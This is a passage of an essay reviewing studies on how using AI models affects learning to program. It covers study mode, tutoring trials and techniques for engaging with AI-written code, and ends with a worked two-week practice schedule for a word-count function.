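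None of these studies isolates the value of trying a problem before asking an AI model for help. Bastani's tutor prompted students for an attempt but also gave hints instead of the solution, so the two effects can't be separated. Giebl's students gained a little from trying before searching, but they used a web page instead of an AI model.

### Asking for explanations

An AI model can also explain ideas and leave the work to the learner. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use ChatGPT or other AI tools, and the rest could use only ordinary sources. When tested without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored about 7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A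 week later, they still scored about 4 points higher than the others, who then averaged 50%.

Both groups spent about the same time learning, so this comparison avoids the problem with Bergh and Vassar's experiment, where the ChatGPT users left early. Students with AI spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching.

Judging by the chat logs, the way students used AI seems to have mattered. About 61% of the users worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things, while 9% had it do the work for them and most of the rest did both. The students who had AI do the work submitted better essays than the group without AI, but they lost this advantage when they wrote another essay unaided a week later. However, that 9% is only a handful of people, and they chose to work that way.

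Other studies had similar results, though their participants also chose how to use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers who asked the AI only about concepts did well on the Trio quiz. A later analysis of the children's Codex experiment found that children who had let Codex solve tasks for them tended to do worse without it.

The essay experiment may also make AI look safer than it is for programmers. Its students were tested mainly on their topic, so leaving some of the writing to ChatGPT gave them more time to learn about it. A beginner who leaves the code to an AI model misses practice in the skill they are trying to learn.

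### Learning modes in commercial assistants

Some companies now build this kind of restraint into their products. In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which guides people through a problem with questions and hints. It runs on written instructions to the model, much like Bastani's tutor. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* warns that this can lead to inconsistent behaviour and mistakes.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some used a version of study mode for sessions of about 40 minutes. The others used Google, YouTube and similar sources, with AI summaries switched off. In microeconomics, the students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher. In neuroscience, the difference wasn't distinguishable from zero, and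 technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own product and hadn't finished the analysis. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the study can't show that the benefit came from study mode's questions and hints. OpenAI reports no later test of retention and doesn't say whether students could use AI in the exams. It is now studying how AI affects nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months, which should provide more evidence of lasting effects.

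### Working on AI-written code before using it

Kazemitabaar, who led the Codex experiment with children, has also tested ways to make people think about code that an AI model has already written. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, built seven of them:

- typing over the code, with an explanation of each part
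- putting its shuffled lines in order
- finding and fixing errors planted in it
- writing the code from an outline in plain language
- answering questions about what parts of it do
- saying what each step should do before seeing the line for it
- stepping through the code and predicting the values of its variables

In the first experiment, researchers divided 82 students from a university data structures course into eight groups with similar scores on a code-tracing test. Seven groups each used one technique on four tasks, while a comparison group got the code with an explanation. Everyone then wrote two similar programs without AI. In the second experiment, 42 students each used improved versions of two techniques as well as the plain code, then filled in missing lines in new programs without AI.

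| What students did with the code | Score without AI, first experiment | Score without AI, second experiment | Time per task, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing required | 32% | 58% | 8 minutes |
| Said what each step should do before seeing it | 58% | 55% | 14 minutes |
| Predicted values | 54% | 64% | 21 minutes |
| Put shuffled lines in order | 54% | not tested | not tested |

None of the differences in the first experiment was statistically significant, not even the gaps of more than 20 points, and each group had only 10 or 11 students. The group that said what each step should do had the highest average in that experiment but the lowest in the second, where again no difference was significant. Students who predicted values did best in the second experiment, in which students also had to explain the code, but they took more than two and a half times as long as those who used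 the plain code. Even if their gain of six points had been reliable, it might have come from the extra time.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues nevertheless recommend asking students for each step before showing it. Their main reason is that students' confidence correlated slightly better with their later scores under this technique (0.26) than with the plain code (0.16). This small difference only weakly supports calling the technique the most effective.

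All the tests took place in the same session as the practice. If predicting and explaining are desirable difficulties, their benefits might appear only after a few days, as the benefits of recalling passages did. The experiments therefore show only that any immediate benefit is too small or variable for experiments of this size to detect.

Puzzles that ask students to reorder shuffled lines of code may deserve another test. Kazemitabaar and colleagues cite a study of CodeTailor, a tool that turns an AI-written solution into such a puzzle. Students in that study learned more from the puzzle than from seeing the solution directly. Typing over the code looks less promising, since students in the first experiment spent about 17 minutes on it, compared with 10 for the plain code, and one called it "extremely annoying".

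### Diagnosing an error before asking for the fix

A learner whose code fails can tell an AI model what they think is wrong and ask whether they are right. Suppose their version of `count_words` returns 3 for "the" and 2 for "cat", both one too high. If they write that the count seems to start at 1 before the next line adds another 1, the model only has to confirm it. The learner has already traced the bug and can write the fix themselves.

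Sungu, who worked on the Turkish trial, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that it had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". Sungu also took part in a newer trial, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), which offers some support for using AI to work through mistakes. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee practised mathematics on a website with videos, feedback and worked solutions. About half, chosen at random, also had an AI tutor that led them through a problem without directly giving the answer. Separately, some students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

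After a mistake, students with the tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right, but they took longer over it. A week later, among students who had been required to get three right answers in a row, those with the tutor scored about three points higher on the first kind of problem they had practised. That difference was only marginally significant, and there was essentially no difference on the matching problem from a topic they hadn't practised. Requiring three right answers in a row didn't clearly improve later scores by itself. But Oreopoulos and colleagues argue that it gave students a reason to understand the help, since someone who copied one answer would soon get stuck on the next question.

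Looking for errors that someone else has planted can be less rewarding. In the first experiment with AI-written code, students looking for planted errors rated their frustration at 73 out of 100, compared with 47 for those given code without them. Six of the 11 students looking for errors said the errors confused them. Others found that the hints soon became corrections, leaving them little to work out. Beginners may first need to see how to diagnose a fault, as Zhang's students did.

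### Closing the answer and returning to it later

Most of the evidence for writing `count_words` again from memory, and after a delay, comes from studies of retrieval practice and spacing that did not involve AI. AI models can make this practice easier to organise by writing the questions.

*Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (An, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this approach in two data science courses with about 60 students. In one week, the instructor paused every 10 to 15 minutes of a lecture for multiple-choice questions that an AI model had written from the course notes. Students saw immediately whether they were right and could try again as often as they liked. The following week, they averaged 89% on a quiz about that material. Two weeks later, they averaged 73% on a quiz about lectures that had included no such questions.

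That gap is more than one standard deviation, about twice the average testing effect in Rowland's review, and the questions during lectures probably don't account for all of it. The quizzes covered different material and may not have been equally hard. Students answered anonymously, with 31 responses to one quiz and 27 to the other, so the researchers couldn't compare each student's two scores. The paper doesn't report whether students could use AI during the quizzes. It also compares AI-written questions with no questions at all, so it doesn't show that they work better than a teacher's.

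The instructor also had to reject about two-thirds of what the model wrote. Some questions gave away their own answers, and one about selecting part of a table had four options, all wrong. A beginner who asks an AI model for practice questions may not notice such mistakes. Newer models probably make fewer of them. A learner can also avoid them by rewriting a tested function from memory, which doesn't require written questions.

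### Two weeks with the word-count function

Suppose a beginner tries to write `count_words` before asking for help, and gets this far:

```python
def count_words(text):
    counts = {}
    for word in text:
        counts[word] += 1
    return counts
```

On "the cat and the dog", Python stops with `KeyError: 't'`, which means the dictionary has no entry for "t". After ten minutes, the beginner shows an AI model the code and the error, and requests a question that would help them find the cause, without any code. The reply might be a question about what `word` contains on the first pass through the loop. They print it, see a single letter, and realise the loop is going through the text letter by letter.

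The learner can't work out the name of a command they have never seen, so they ask the model how to break a text into words and learn about `split`. Now the error is `KeyError: 'the'`. This time, before asking, they explain that "the" has no count yet, so there is nothing to add 1 to. The model's answer confirms this, and they write the two missing lines.

They could then practise the function over two weeks:

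| Day | What the learner does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tries to write the function without AI | 10 minutes |
| 1 | Gets hints from an AI model and repairs the code | 8 minutes |
| 1 | Closes the code, does something else for a while, then writes it again and checks it | 5 minutes |
| 4 | Writes it from memory and checks it | 5 minutes |
| 14 | Writes it from memory, checks it, and changes it to count letters | 7 minutes |

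A learner who gets stuck on day 4 or day 14 studies the correct version and tries again the next day. Counting letters on day 14 only requires removing `.split()`, though the function then counts spaces too. The learner's first attempt looped through the letters by mistake, so they may well remember what removing `.split()` does.

This schedule is an untested illustration. Its order follows the research on trying first, feedback and spaced recall, but the times are invented and other gaps might work better.

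The whole schedule takes 35 minutes. Asking for the function, pasting it in and testing it on one sentence might take two, so using the schedule for twenty functions would add about eleven hours. The learner is unlikely to recover that time by writing faster, because asking for a short function takes about as long as writing one they know. They could, however, learn to notice wrong counts, explain them and adapt the code. That may be worth half an hour for a pattern as common as counting with a dictionary, but not for a command they will use once.

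### Skipped steps and overload

A learner working alone can skip any of these steps, and many probably will, because they can always ask for the full answer and harder practice tends to feel less useful than it is. In the second experiment with AI-written code, 15 of the 42 students were reluctant to predict values because it took so long. OpenAI found that students varied widely in how much they used study mode, even during sessions set aside for it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues cite research in which people rated designs that made them think about an AI's advice lower than designs that let them rely on it too much.

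A teacher can make the steps compulsory, for instance by asking students to rewrite part of their homework in class without AI. Someone learning alone could set a ten-minute timer before asking AI for help, and mark the next recall day in a calendar.

Extra steps can also overload a beginner. Some of the students who put shuffled lines of code in order called it "overwhelming" or "mentally exhausting", even though they were already taking a data structures course. Someone in their first week of Python would have even more to hold in mind. Withholding code can leave a beginner stuck, too. Mihaylova and colleagues cite work by Xiao and colleagues in which more concrete hints sometimes helped novices when abstract ones weren't enough.

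A beginner who is still lost after two or three hints would probably do better to ask for the whole function and study it as a worked example.
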